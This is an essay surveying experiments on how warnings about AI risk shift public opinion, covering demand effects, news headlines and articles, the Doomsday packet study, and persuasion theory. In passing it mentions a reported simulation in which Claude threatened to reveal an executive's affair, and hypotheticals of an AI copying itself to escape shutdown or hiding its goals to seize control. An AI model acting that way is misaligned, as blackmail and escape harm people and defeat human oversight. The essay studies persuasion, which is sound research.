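A demand effect is the most serious rival explanation for the Harvard result. The audience had just heard from an author who plainly thought the danger was high, and was then asked the same question again. Kestin and Soares acknowledged that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers. They noted that the survey was anonymous, but anonymity reduces that pressure without removing it.

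Experiments with a comparison group have some protection here. As de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, explain, if two groups feel the same pressure to please, it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. In a before-and-after study the subtraction is between two moments:

*measured change = real change + (pressure after − pressure before)*

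The audience probably felt some of this pressure before the talk, since everyone in the hall knew the book's title. The pressure was presumably greater afterwards, and the 6.4 points include the effect of any increase.

Researchers usually express the size of a demand effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Converting it to percentage points shows how much it could matter here. Answers spread evenly between 0% and 100% would have a standard deviation of 29 points, so 30 is a reasonable guess for an audience this divided.

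De Quidt and his co-authors told some participants in online games that they expected people to do more than usual, and told others they expected less. The two groups ended up 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations apart, so a hint in one direction perhaps has half that effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from 52 studies and puts the average effect of such cues at 0.21 standard deviations.

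| Assumed demand effect (standard deviations) | In percentage points | Left of the 6.4-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 (half the smallest gap in the online games) | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.15 (half the largest gap) | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.21 (average in the meta-analysis) | 6.3 | 0.1 |

So an ordinary demand effect could account for a quarter of the Harvard result or for nearly all of it. If the answers were less spread out than assumed, each demand effect would be smaller in points and would explain less of the rise.

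Some evidence favours the upper rows. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson told some of their 12,000 participants what the researchers hoped to find, and this made no difference to the results. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. But most of this evidence comes from people alone at a screen, answering strangers, and a hall full of people who have just applauded the author may respond differently. The meta-analysis also found that effects varied a great deal between settings, and that in some settings people went against what the researchers wanted. If many people in the Harvard audience did the same, the talk had a larger effect than the figures suggest.

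Asking the same question twice seems to be a minor problem. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran six experiments with more than 13,000 Americans. Those who answered both before and after showed slightly smaller effects than those who answered only afterwards, perhaps because people like to be consistent. Asking twice also made the results much more precise. However, all six experiments had a comparison condition, which the Harvard study lacked.

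It is still a better design than asking people to report their own change. Wilson had 100 people read a short text about AI risk and then say how it had affected their concern, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. He did not ask how concerned they were beforehand, and 20 of them were his friends and relatives. In *Study Report*, Travis M. randomly assigned 403 people to short or long descriptions of AI's dangers. Concern was 0.14 points higher with the long descriptions on a scale from 0 to 4, a statistically insignificant difference. Because the short descriptions were also warnings, this measures only the effect of the extra detail.

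At the Harvard event, the average estimate probably did rise on the night, by about two to five points, mostly among people who were fairly new to the argument. It is less certain that Soares's reasoning caused the rise. An hour of any serious discussion of AI might have had the same effect, and ruling that out would have required a second audience that heard a different talk.

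## Tests that compare messages

Several teams have tested written warnings on more than 15,000 people in total, using the kind of comparison group that the Harvard study lacked. Their experiments are the best evidence for the third premise, that the message caused the difference, though none of them used a talk or a film.

### Compared with what?

Suppose researchers randomly split 300 people into three groups of 100 and ask everyone how worried they are about AI, from 0 to 10. People who read nothing average 5.0. People who read a neutral explanation of how chatbots work average 5.4, and people who read a warning average 6.0.

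The warning's effect is 1.0 compared with reading nothing and 0.6 compared with reading the explanation. The 1.0 includes the effect of being reminded that AI exists, so the 0.6 is closer to the effect of the warning's content. Comparing two warnings would probably give an even smaller number, as in Travis M.'s test of long and short descriptions.

Random assignment makes groups similar but not identical. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, two groups of 100 will typically differ by about 0.35 points by luck alone. So the gap of 0.6 could be luck, but the gap of 1.0 very probably isn't. With 1,000 people in each group, the typical gap from luck shrinks to 0.11.

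### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics such as Emily Bender argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

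Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines about existential risk, each with its opening lines. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

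The table gives the effects of the existential headlines, compared with no headlines.

| Question | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
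| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happens | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted the p-values upwards, because with that many tests, three or four would be significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

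The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms came in May, when those who had read about extinction thought such harms would matter less, by 0.42. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment, and it didn't reappear in a larger sample in June. The June sample included no Britons, so it couldn't show a reaction specific to British readers, but there's no particular reason to expect one.

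In February the same headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by about two thirds as much as they raised the existential rating. Perhaps stories about extinction make AI seem more powerful in general. If so, Bender is wrong that these stories distract people but may be right that they work as hype.

Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as concern, but the ratings in the table are closer to beliefs. Their capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and they came to doubt it because it could mix up likelihood and impact. The wording also combines two different beliefs, since someone can think AI is capable of ending humanity and be quite sure that it won't.

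Ratings also don't force people to choose. Someone can give both kinds of danger 9 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to pick one to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, makes a similar point. It treats the experiments as evidence that warnings about extinction don't distract individuals, but leaves open whether they affect research funding or regulators' attention.

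### Articles for and against AI

In May 2024, researchers with funding from Georgia State University tested mock news articles on a sample that matched the American population in age, sex, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 people read nothing else, while 829 people read an article of about 400 words on AI's benefits and 877 read one of similar length on its risks. Both articles covered everyday matters such as jobs, medicine, policing and schools. On schools, for example, the benefits article promised personalised lessons, and the risks article warned that pupils might never learn to write.

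The effects below are in points on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the control group.

| Outcome | After the positive article | After the negative article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's future impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
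| Trust in science to solve problems | No clear change | −0.22 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The negative article had at least twice the effect of the positive one on every outcome. It also lowered people's trust in science as a whole, which few people who warn about AI would want. (The published results give identical figures for the second and third outcomes. That may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

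The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than thirty seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to rush through. If the three groups started out equal, more than a third of the people who received an article were removed. Impatient people remained in the control group but not in the other two, so the groups no longer differed only by chance. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because both groups lost people in the same way. Their views on AI's future impact differed by 1.2 points, which is large for a minute or two of reading.

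*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment from before ChatGPT's release in which a much shorter message had much less effect. Some participants read a single sentence presenting AI as social progress, and others read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw neither sentence, 59% among those who read the hopeful one and 55% among those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity". The researchers also showed some participants pictures, including menacing robots from films, which made no difference to opinions.

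In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effects on the environment. Bad news raised support for regulation and good news lowered it. In the experiment with mock news articles, by contrast, praise for AI had not changed support for regulation. The environmental messages were about one specific problem, which may have made the purpose of a law easier to see.

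### The Doomsday packet

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes how people think about it. They paid Americans with no background in computer science to read a packet of articles, seven or eight pages long, and to answer questions before and after. Four packets were neutral in tone, two about language models and two about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. For each subject, one packet used human-like wording and the other did not. The wording made almost no difference to readers' views of AI.

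Hou and colleagues also wanted to check that reading could change people's answers at all within one session, so they gave a fifth group a "Doomsday" packet. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Of the 815 people who passed a reading test, 97 had read this packet.

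Although the experiment had five groups, the researchers analysed the Doomsday packet as a before-and-after study, comparing its 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. They reported Bayes factors, the kind of ratio that Kestin and Soares calculated at Harvard. Agreement that AI is good for society fell, with a Bayes factor of 147,324, and so did confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. Average agreement with the item on fear of losing control of AI also fell slightly, but the Bayes factor was only 0.68, which is inconclusive.

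That last result is odd, since much of the packet was about AI escaping control. It probably arose because the questions changed. Beforehand, participants said whether they agreed with statements such as "AI systems are able to influence people's opinions and decisions", which few would dispute. Afterwards, they judged bolder statements, such as the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell in all five groups, but least among people who had read the Doomsday packet.

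Hou and colleagues didn't compare the Doomsday readers with the neutral groups, but their appendix gives the averages needed to do it. All three outcomes use five-point scales.

| Outcome | Change after the Doomsday packet | Average change after the neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Safety testing is effective | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
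| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

Fear of losing control seemed not to change, but it rose when measured against a comparison group. The other two effects also look bigger in this comparison, because the neutral packets had made people slightly more positive about AI and more confident in testing. Half a point is an eighth of the scale, the size Hou and colleagues had chosen to count as "small but meaningful".

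As in the invented example, the result depends on the comparison group. The Doomsday readers' fear of losing control was about 0.2 points higher than that of people who had read about language models, a difference that could be due to chance. It was almost 0.6 points higher than that of people who had read about recommendation systems. People who have just read several pages about film suggestions may think of Netflix when they consider whether anyone could turn an AI off, which could lower their fear.

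The packet changed some answers but had little or no effect on whether people blamed users or developers for harm, or on their overall expectation that AI would replace human workers. This pattern is mild evidence against the idea that readers just gave gloomier answers to please the researchers.

Participants also described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot before reading, and a different one afterward. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that people used more human-like language about AI after the Doomsday packet. But they give a Bayes factor of 2.671, and by the thresholds in their appendix, anything below 3 is inconclusive. In the next paragraph they describe a value of 2.893 as weak. The figure for this task isn't in the appendix tables, so it's unclear whether the number or the word "strong" is wrong. Because the pictures differed, people may also have found it more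 natural to describe the second one in human terms. It would be safer not to rely on this finding.

### One warning against another

Campaigners often want to know which warning works best, which requires comparing warnings with each other. AI Impacts did this in an informal 2024 poll. The arguments that raised risk estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using very destructive tools or events moving too fast. Arguments that AI systems would become a rival species or pursue their own goals raised them less.

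Two of the real arguments did worse than the dummy one about music production, and the appeal to expert opinion did worst. Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who ran the poll, found this interesting because people who worry about AI often cite experts in public. A reader suggested that the argument gave participants who trusted experts a reason to lower their estimates, because it said experts give extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", while participants had started with an average estimate of 24%. A speaker who quotes a survey of researchers could have the same effect on an audience that is already more worried than the researchers.

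The ranking is shaky, though, because the 500 people were split among eleven arguments, leaving about 45 for each. The finding that estimates fell when counterarguments appeared below the argument is also shaky. It comes from an earlier round with only 40 people, whom the researchers compared with people in later rounds instead of assigning everyone at random.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Severin Field tested warnings on people who know the technology well. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: a summary of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants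 rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Concern rose slightly, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Field suggested that experts hold firm worldviews and may be defensive about them. This fits the Harvard result, in which people who already knew the subject changed their answers least. But only 87 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and an effect as large as the Doomsday packet's could easily go undetected in groups that small. Also, only 111 of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI safety.

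Much larger samples can detect subtler differences between warnings. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports Tabi Ward's test of short stories about facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics. Concern rose after every story, and it rose more after the versions with a victim. The difference between versions is the stronger finding, because the rise is only a before-and-after result. Other researchers have asked which dangers make people most willing to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes one such trial, which the Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults.

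### How the answer format changes the result

In June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi used two scales to measure how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe. The headlines about extinction raised this rating by 0.25 points on the scale from 1 to 5, or 6% of the scale's range, and by 0.31 points on the scale from 1 to 10, or 3% of its range. The increase on the longer scale was no longer significant after adjustment. If they had used only that scale in June, they would have had to report that the February result failed to replicate.

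Ranges hide smaller changes, as they did at Harvard. One button in the AI Impacts poll covered 5–25%, so someone could quadruple their estimate without changing their answer. Even so, people in the poll changed their answers about as often with buttons as when typing a number.

Researchers also have to turn each range into a single number to calculate an average. Kestin and Soares used midpoints, which would make 5–25% count as 15%. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which makes it about 11%. The four-point gap between these methods is three times the average effect of the arguments in the poll. Percentages from different surveys are therefore hard to compare, even when the questions look alike. This matters less within one experiment, because both groups answer in the same format.

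### From text to film

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to watch either a video warning about AI or something else. The Existential Risk Observatory's video surveys came close, but everyone in them saw a warning. So nobody can say how much of any change in viewers' opinions after a film like *The AI Doc* is due to the film itself.

It isn't certain that film has more impact than text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a study of methods in international relations, compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with pictures, and a short text. The video didn't provoke the strongest emotions, although the researchers had expected it to. However, an AI-generated clip is a poor substitute for a documentary or a good speaker, and the subject wasn't AI.

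Outside an experiment, people can also avoid a message, as with the partisan news that Arceneaux and Johnson studied. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with chatbots, raises the same problem but notes that survey experiments could also understate persuasion, since people may trust a familiar chatbot more than an unfamiliar one. Similarly, someone who has followed Hank Green for ten years may take a warning from him more seriously than the same words in an online survey.

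### How far answers move

Dividing each effect by the length of its scale makes the main experiments easier to compare.

| Outcome | Warning | Compared with | Effect | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society | Doomsday packet | Neutral articles about AI | −0.50 | 13% |
| AI's impact on jobs, health care and so on | Negative news article | Definition of AI | −0.80 | 13% |
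| Support for developing AI | Negative news article | Definition of AI | −0.67 | 11% |
| Humans may lose control of AI | Doomsday packet | Neutral articles about AI | +0.41 | 10% |
| AI is capable of causing a catastrophe | Five headlines | No headlines | +0.25 to +0.31 | 3–7% |
| Importance of federal regulation | Negative news article | Definition of AI | +0.21 | 4% |

An average change of half a point on a five-point scale is equivalent to half the readers moving one step, say from "neutral" to "slightly negative", and the other half not moving. For regulation, the change is equivalent to about one reader in five moving one step on a seven-point scale.

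Warnings thus seem to change people's general opinion of AI more than their beliefs about catastrophe or their views on regulation. The length of the warnings may explain part of this pattern, since seven pages might persuade people more than five headlines. But length can't explain why support for developing AI fell three times as much as support for regulating it rose, because both results came from the same people reading the same article.

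## How listeners weigh the speaker, the argument and the story

Experiments with comparison groups show that a warning can change people's answers, but not which part of the warning changed them. After Paul Christiano told his Toronto audience that AI might take over within three years, three listeners could have given a pollster the same answer for different reasons. One may have found his reasoning convincing, another may have trusted him because he helped to invent the way chatbots are trained, and a third may have been left with a frightening scene in mind.

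### Two routes to a changed mind

The best-known theory of how messages persuade people is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about arguments: comparing them with what one already knows, looking for holes and working out what follows. In the model, a message changes an attitude roughly like this:

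1. A listener hears a message and learns something about who is giving it.
2. How hard she thinks about it depends on her motivation and her ability. Motivation rises if the outcome will affect her. Ability falls if she is distracted or doesn't know the subject.
3. If both are high, she judges the arguments themselves. Good ones make her think of reasons to agree, while bad ones make her think of objections and may push her the other way. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route.
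4. If either is low, she relies on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or charm. This is the peripheral route.
5. If she took the central route, her new attitude should last longer and affect her behaviour more, because she has connected it to other things she believes.

Most listeners fall between the two extremes, and the same person can take different routes during one film. Dana, the bookkeeper who watched *The AI Doc*, would probably think hard about a claim that AI will soon do her job, since she has a stake in it and knows what the job involves. She may care just as much about whether training teaches AI systems to deceive people, but she can't check that, so she has to consider who is making the claim.

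### An exam next year, or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the model on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students thought they were rating the sound quality of recordings for a campus radio station. Each heard the same man argue that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating.

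Half the students had read that the exam might begin the following year, when it would affect them, and the rest that it might begin in ten years. Half heard strong arguments, supported by statistics and evidence such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had brought in the exam. The others heard weak arguments based on opinion and anecdote, such as that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Half also believed that the recording was based on a report by a national commission led by a Princeton professor, while the rest believed that a class at a local high school had written the report.

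The table gives the average attitude to the exam in each of the eight groups, in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, from the commission | +0.64 | +0.40 |
| Strong, from the school class | +0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, from the commission | −0.38 | +0.25 |
| Weak, from the school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

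Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments produced attitudes about 1.1 standard deviations more favourable than weak ones, while the source made a difference of only 0.1. Among students who would have graduated long before it took effect, argument strength made a difference of 0.3 and the source 0.7.

A separate group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18. Only two of the eight groups differed reliably from them, and both had heard strong arguments about an exam that might affect them. The groups that heard weak arguments from the school class were less favourable than the students who heard nothing. This could be chance, or weak arguments from an unimpressive source may reduce support.

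Students recalled about four of the eight strong arguments and three of the weak ones, but how many they recalled had almost no relation to whether they agreed. A viewer who can recite the case for AI danger a week later may therefore not have accepted it.

Other experiments found the same pattern. Chaiken (1980) found that likable speakers swayed uninvolved listeners, while a larger number of arguments swayed involved ones. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found this pattern in magazine advertisements featuring sports celebrities. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction.

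In the Missouri experiment, Petty and his co-authors chose their strong arguments by testing which ones made other students think favourable thoughts. The experiment therefore shows that strong arguments persuade people who are paying attention, but it doesn't show someone writing a talk what makes an argument strong. An argument that is strong in this sense can also be false.

Johnson and Eagly pointed out in a review of this research that "involvement" also has more than one meaning. They found that people with a practical stake in an issue responded to good arguments, while people whose values were at stake tended to resist however good the arguments were. A warning that AI will take over within three years gives everyone a practical stake, so it should make listeners examine the case more closely. That helps the speaker only if the case is good. But an engineer who has devoted her career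 to building AI may hear the same warning as an accusation and resist it even if the case is good.

### One process or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argued that the two routes are really one. They imagined an environmental specialist, Dr Smith, who says governments should ban freon, a gas then common in refrigerators, because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener already believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, so she agrees. Another has no view on ozone but believes that experts are usually right, so he agrees too. Both have combined a rule they already held with new evidence. Kruglanski and Thompson compared arguments and cues to caplets and tablets of the same painkiller, which can differ in dose but work the same way.

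Kruglanski and Thompson argue that experiments like the one in Missouri found two routes because the researchers made one kind of evidence easier to use than the other. Students could absorb "a Princeton professor" in a second, but they needed several minutes' concentration to follow eight arguments. When Kruglanski and Thompson instead described a speaker's expertise at length, it had more influence on motivated listeners.

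Petty, Wheeler and Bizer replied in the same journal that the model had never treated everything about a speaker as just a cue. A speaker's good looks, for example, are evidence if she is advertising a beauty product. They argued that the routes differ in how carefully people think, and that some attitudes change without any reasoning, as when people come to like something because they encountered it over a good meal. This reply answers the charge that the model equates speakers with shortcuts, but it also makes the model harder to test. If expertise can serve as a cue, an argument or a reason to listen more closely, the model can fit almost any result.

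The Missouri data offer some support for Kruglanski. Students who heard strong arguments rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, against 4.9 for those who heard weak ones. The author's actual credentials made less difference, as students rated the commission 6.8 and the school class 5.7. They evidently judged the source partly by the arguments, so the two are hard to separate even in an experiment designed to do so.

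They are even harder to separate in a talk about AI. When Tristan Harris quoted AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction, he was appealing to authority, but specialists' opinions are also evidence, and a layperson can sensibly give them some weight. Both theories predict that she will make little use of a technical argument she can't follow, however much she cares about the subject.

### The speaker

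Listeners find speakers credible who seem knowledgeable and honest. In a 1993 meta-analysis, Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell found that differences between speakers explained about 9% of the variation in how far messages persuaded people, and that differences in expertise explained about 16%. These averages are probably too high because they come from studies in which the speaker had a statistically significant effect. They also combine situations that can differ widely, as in the Missouri table, where the same credentials mattered a great deal to one group and hardly at all to the other.

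Many of the people who know most about AI have worked for the companies that sell it, which can make listeners doubt their honesty. The journalist who dismissed Christiano's lecture thought his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board undercut his message. Another listener might trust him more, reasoning that a board member has little to gain by calling his own organisation's products dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton avoided some of this difficulty by leaving Google before he gave his warnings.

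Kruglanski and Thompson describe an experiment in which people paid closer attention to arguments from a socially attractive source. This increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak. A celebrity who presents a muddled case for AI danger could therefore be less persuasive than a stranger making the same case.

Viewers can also dismiss a speaker. Till (2025), in *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, randomly assigned 470 German-speaking adults to watch either four minutes of a YouTuber calling science a lie or footage unrelated to science. Those who saw the YouTuber rated him and his video poorly, and their attitudes to science hardly changed. If anything, they came to trust scientists slightly more, although Till had not planned the analysis that found this. Most participants already liked science. People who are equally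 sure that fears about AI are nonsense might dismiss a warning in the same way.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

A speaker can ignore objections, mention them or answer them. Suppose Christiano wants to persuade people that AI could escape human control, and many of them think someone could just switch it off. A one-sided talk ignores this objection. A talk that says "some people think we could switch it off, and they may be right" mentions it. A talk answers it by explaining how an AI might copy itself to other computers before anyone noticed a problem.

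Daniel O'Keefe's meta-analysis *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) combined 107 comparisons between one-sided and two-sided messages. Two-sided messages that answered objections were more persuasive than one-sided ones (average correlation about 0.08), while those that only mentioned objections were less persuasive (about −0.05). If survey responses have a standard deviation of 30 points, as they might in a divided audience, answering objections would gain about five points over a one-sided message, and only mentioning them would lose about three.

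This fits the AI Impacts poll, in which people tended to lower their estimates when counterarguments appeared without replies. It also suggests judging *The AI Doc* by whether viewers see a reply to the optimists, who make their case after the pessimists and before the film turns to the race between companies. Viewers who take the race as that reply have seen the objections dealt with, but those who don't see the connection have seen two groups of experts contradict each other and may reasonably conclude that nobody knows.

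Till cites a meta-analysis of attempts to correct misinformation, which found that corrections worked better when they explained the issue than when they only labelled a claim false. In Till's own experiment, some viewers saw critical comments under the video. They tended to find factual comments more informative and trustworthy than personal attacks, but neither kind changed the video's effect. The video had little effect to begin with, so this is a weak test of whether replies work.

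Discussing objections can inform listeners as well as persuade them. A speaker who raises a good objection and admits to having no answer will probably persuade fewer people but give the audience a more accurate idea of the debate. Harris and Raskin's "shared frame of reference" seems to require this honesty, while a campaign for public pressure might not.

### Stories

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied what happens when readers become absorbed in a story, a state they called transportation. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), they had people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed, picturing the events and feeling for the characters, were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted the story, for example about how much freedom of movement psychiatric patients should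 have.

That result alone might just mean that people who already held such beliefs enjoyed the story more. So in another experiment, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made it harder to become absorbed, and the story influenced them less. Absorbed readers also marked fewer passages when asked to pick out anything that didn't ring true. They were concentrating hard, as people do on Petty and Cacioppo's central route, but they were following events rather than testing claims.

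It generally made no difference whether Green and Brock labelled the story as fact or fiction. A film about a future that hasn't happened could therefore persuade viewers as well as a true story would, which is a concern for anyone who wants them to judge how likely that future is.

Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis found that reading or watching a story had an average correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that fit the story and 0.19 with attitudes that fit it. These correlations are equivalent to differences of a third to two fifths of a standard deviation. But the meta-analysis compared people who received a story with people who didn't, so it doesn't show that stories work better than arguments. Tabi Ward's test of AI warnings comes closer to showing that, because concern rose more after stories about one victim than after versions with statistics.

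Stories can mislead people about probability. Suppose a video tells how a company builds a powerful AI, the AI hides its goals, the government ignores the signs, the AI gains control of factories, and people lose control for good. Even if each of these five steps has a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Adding detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. AI could also cause a catastrophe in many ways that the story leaves out. A viewer absorbed in the story may overlook both points and come away with a higher estimate of the risk because the video was well made.

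### Does one message divide people or move them together?

Listeners' values also affect how they react to a new technology. To study this effect, a team led by the law professor Dan Kahan chose nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of atoms, because few Americans knew much about it (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*). In December 2006, the team gave about 1,500 people a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others read the definition and two paragraphs, one on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles.

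The extra information had no effect on the average person. On a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers mean that benefits outweigh risks, the average was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. But when Kahan and his colleagues divided people by their values, they found that two groups had moved apart:

| Group | Definition only | With benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| People who favour individual freedom and traditional authority | 2.65 | 2.81 |
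| People who favour equality and collective responsibility | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Kahan's explanation is cultural cognition, people's tendency to believe that activities they admire are safe and those they dislike are dangerous. Someone who admires free markets has a reason to doubt claims that could justify regulation, while someone who blames industry for inequality finds them easier to believe. Each reader could find support in one of the two paragraphs.

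The journal version of the study, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), presents this as strong evidence, which seems too generous. Each group moved by only 0.16 points. Kahan and his colleagues tested whether the gap between the groups had changed, not whether each group had moved, and they used a one-tailed test, which reaches significance more easily. They did predict the direction of the change in advance, which counts in their favour.

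The study also shows why researchers shouldn't infer persuasion from a link between knowledge and opinion. Among people who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47% of the rest. This gap probably reflects self-selection, in which people who worry less about technology are more likely to read about it, rather than an effect of learning about nanotechnology. The familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, guns and the internet, and learning about nanotechnology can't have caused that.

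*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) collects the research, including a second experiment in which the team attributed the arguments to fictional policy experts. Participants saw each expert's photograph and a list of books with titles that hinted at his values, such as *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*. When an expert with traditional values defended nanotechnology and an egalitarian one wanted to suspend it, participants were more divided than they had been without experts. Participants switched sides when the experts did. When experts of both kinds appeared equally often on each side, participants still disagreed, but their values no longer predicted which side they took.

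So people relied more on experts who seemed to share their values than on their own first reactions to the arguments. An AI warning from someone conservatives see as a progressive campaigner might therefore divide an audience, even if the same words from a politically mixed panel would not.

### Persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). He argues that people on opposite sides of an issue generally respond to information by moving in the same direction and by similar amounts, so they stay about as far apart as before. The book draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to his profile on the website of EGAP, a research network.

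In one experiment, described in a 2019 draft of Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel*, some participants read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for replacing the American tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. The article raised support for a flat tax by between half a point and a full point on a seven-point scale, among both Democrats and Republicans, although Coppock thought it was the kind of article that would change few minds because it was a thousand words long, complicated and short of evidence. It also raised support among people who work in politics, who might have been expected to have firm views already.

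Coppock accepts that a large enough experiment will nearly always find that one group moved somewhat more than another. His firmer claim is that information rarely pushes some people away from the view it supports. A typical article or video moves people by about five percentage points, and the draft reports that a third to a half of that effect remains after ten days.

He also distinguishes between changing someone's mind and winning their approval. In his example, an uncle spends Thanksgiving arguing for tougher border security. His progressive relative is furious, and her liking for him falls from 90 to 8 out of 100. But her support for spending on border security other than a wall rises from 20 to 25, because he mentioned threats she hadn't considered. Someone who leaves an angry comment under a video about AI may likewise have become a little more worried.

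In the same example, her support for the border wall itself falls from 2 to 1 because the argument strengthened her association between the wall and people she dislikes. Coppock calls this a group cue and mostly sets such cues aside. Kahan's fictional experts supplied group cues, so the two researchers' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

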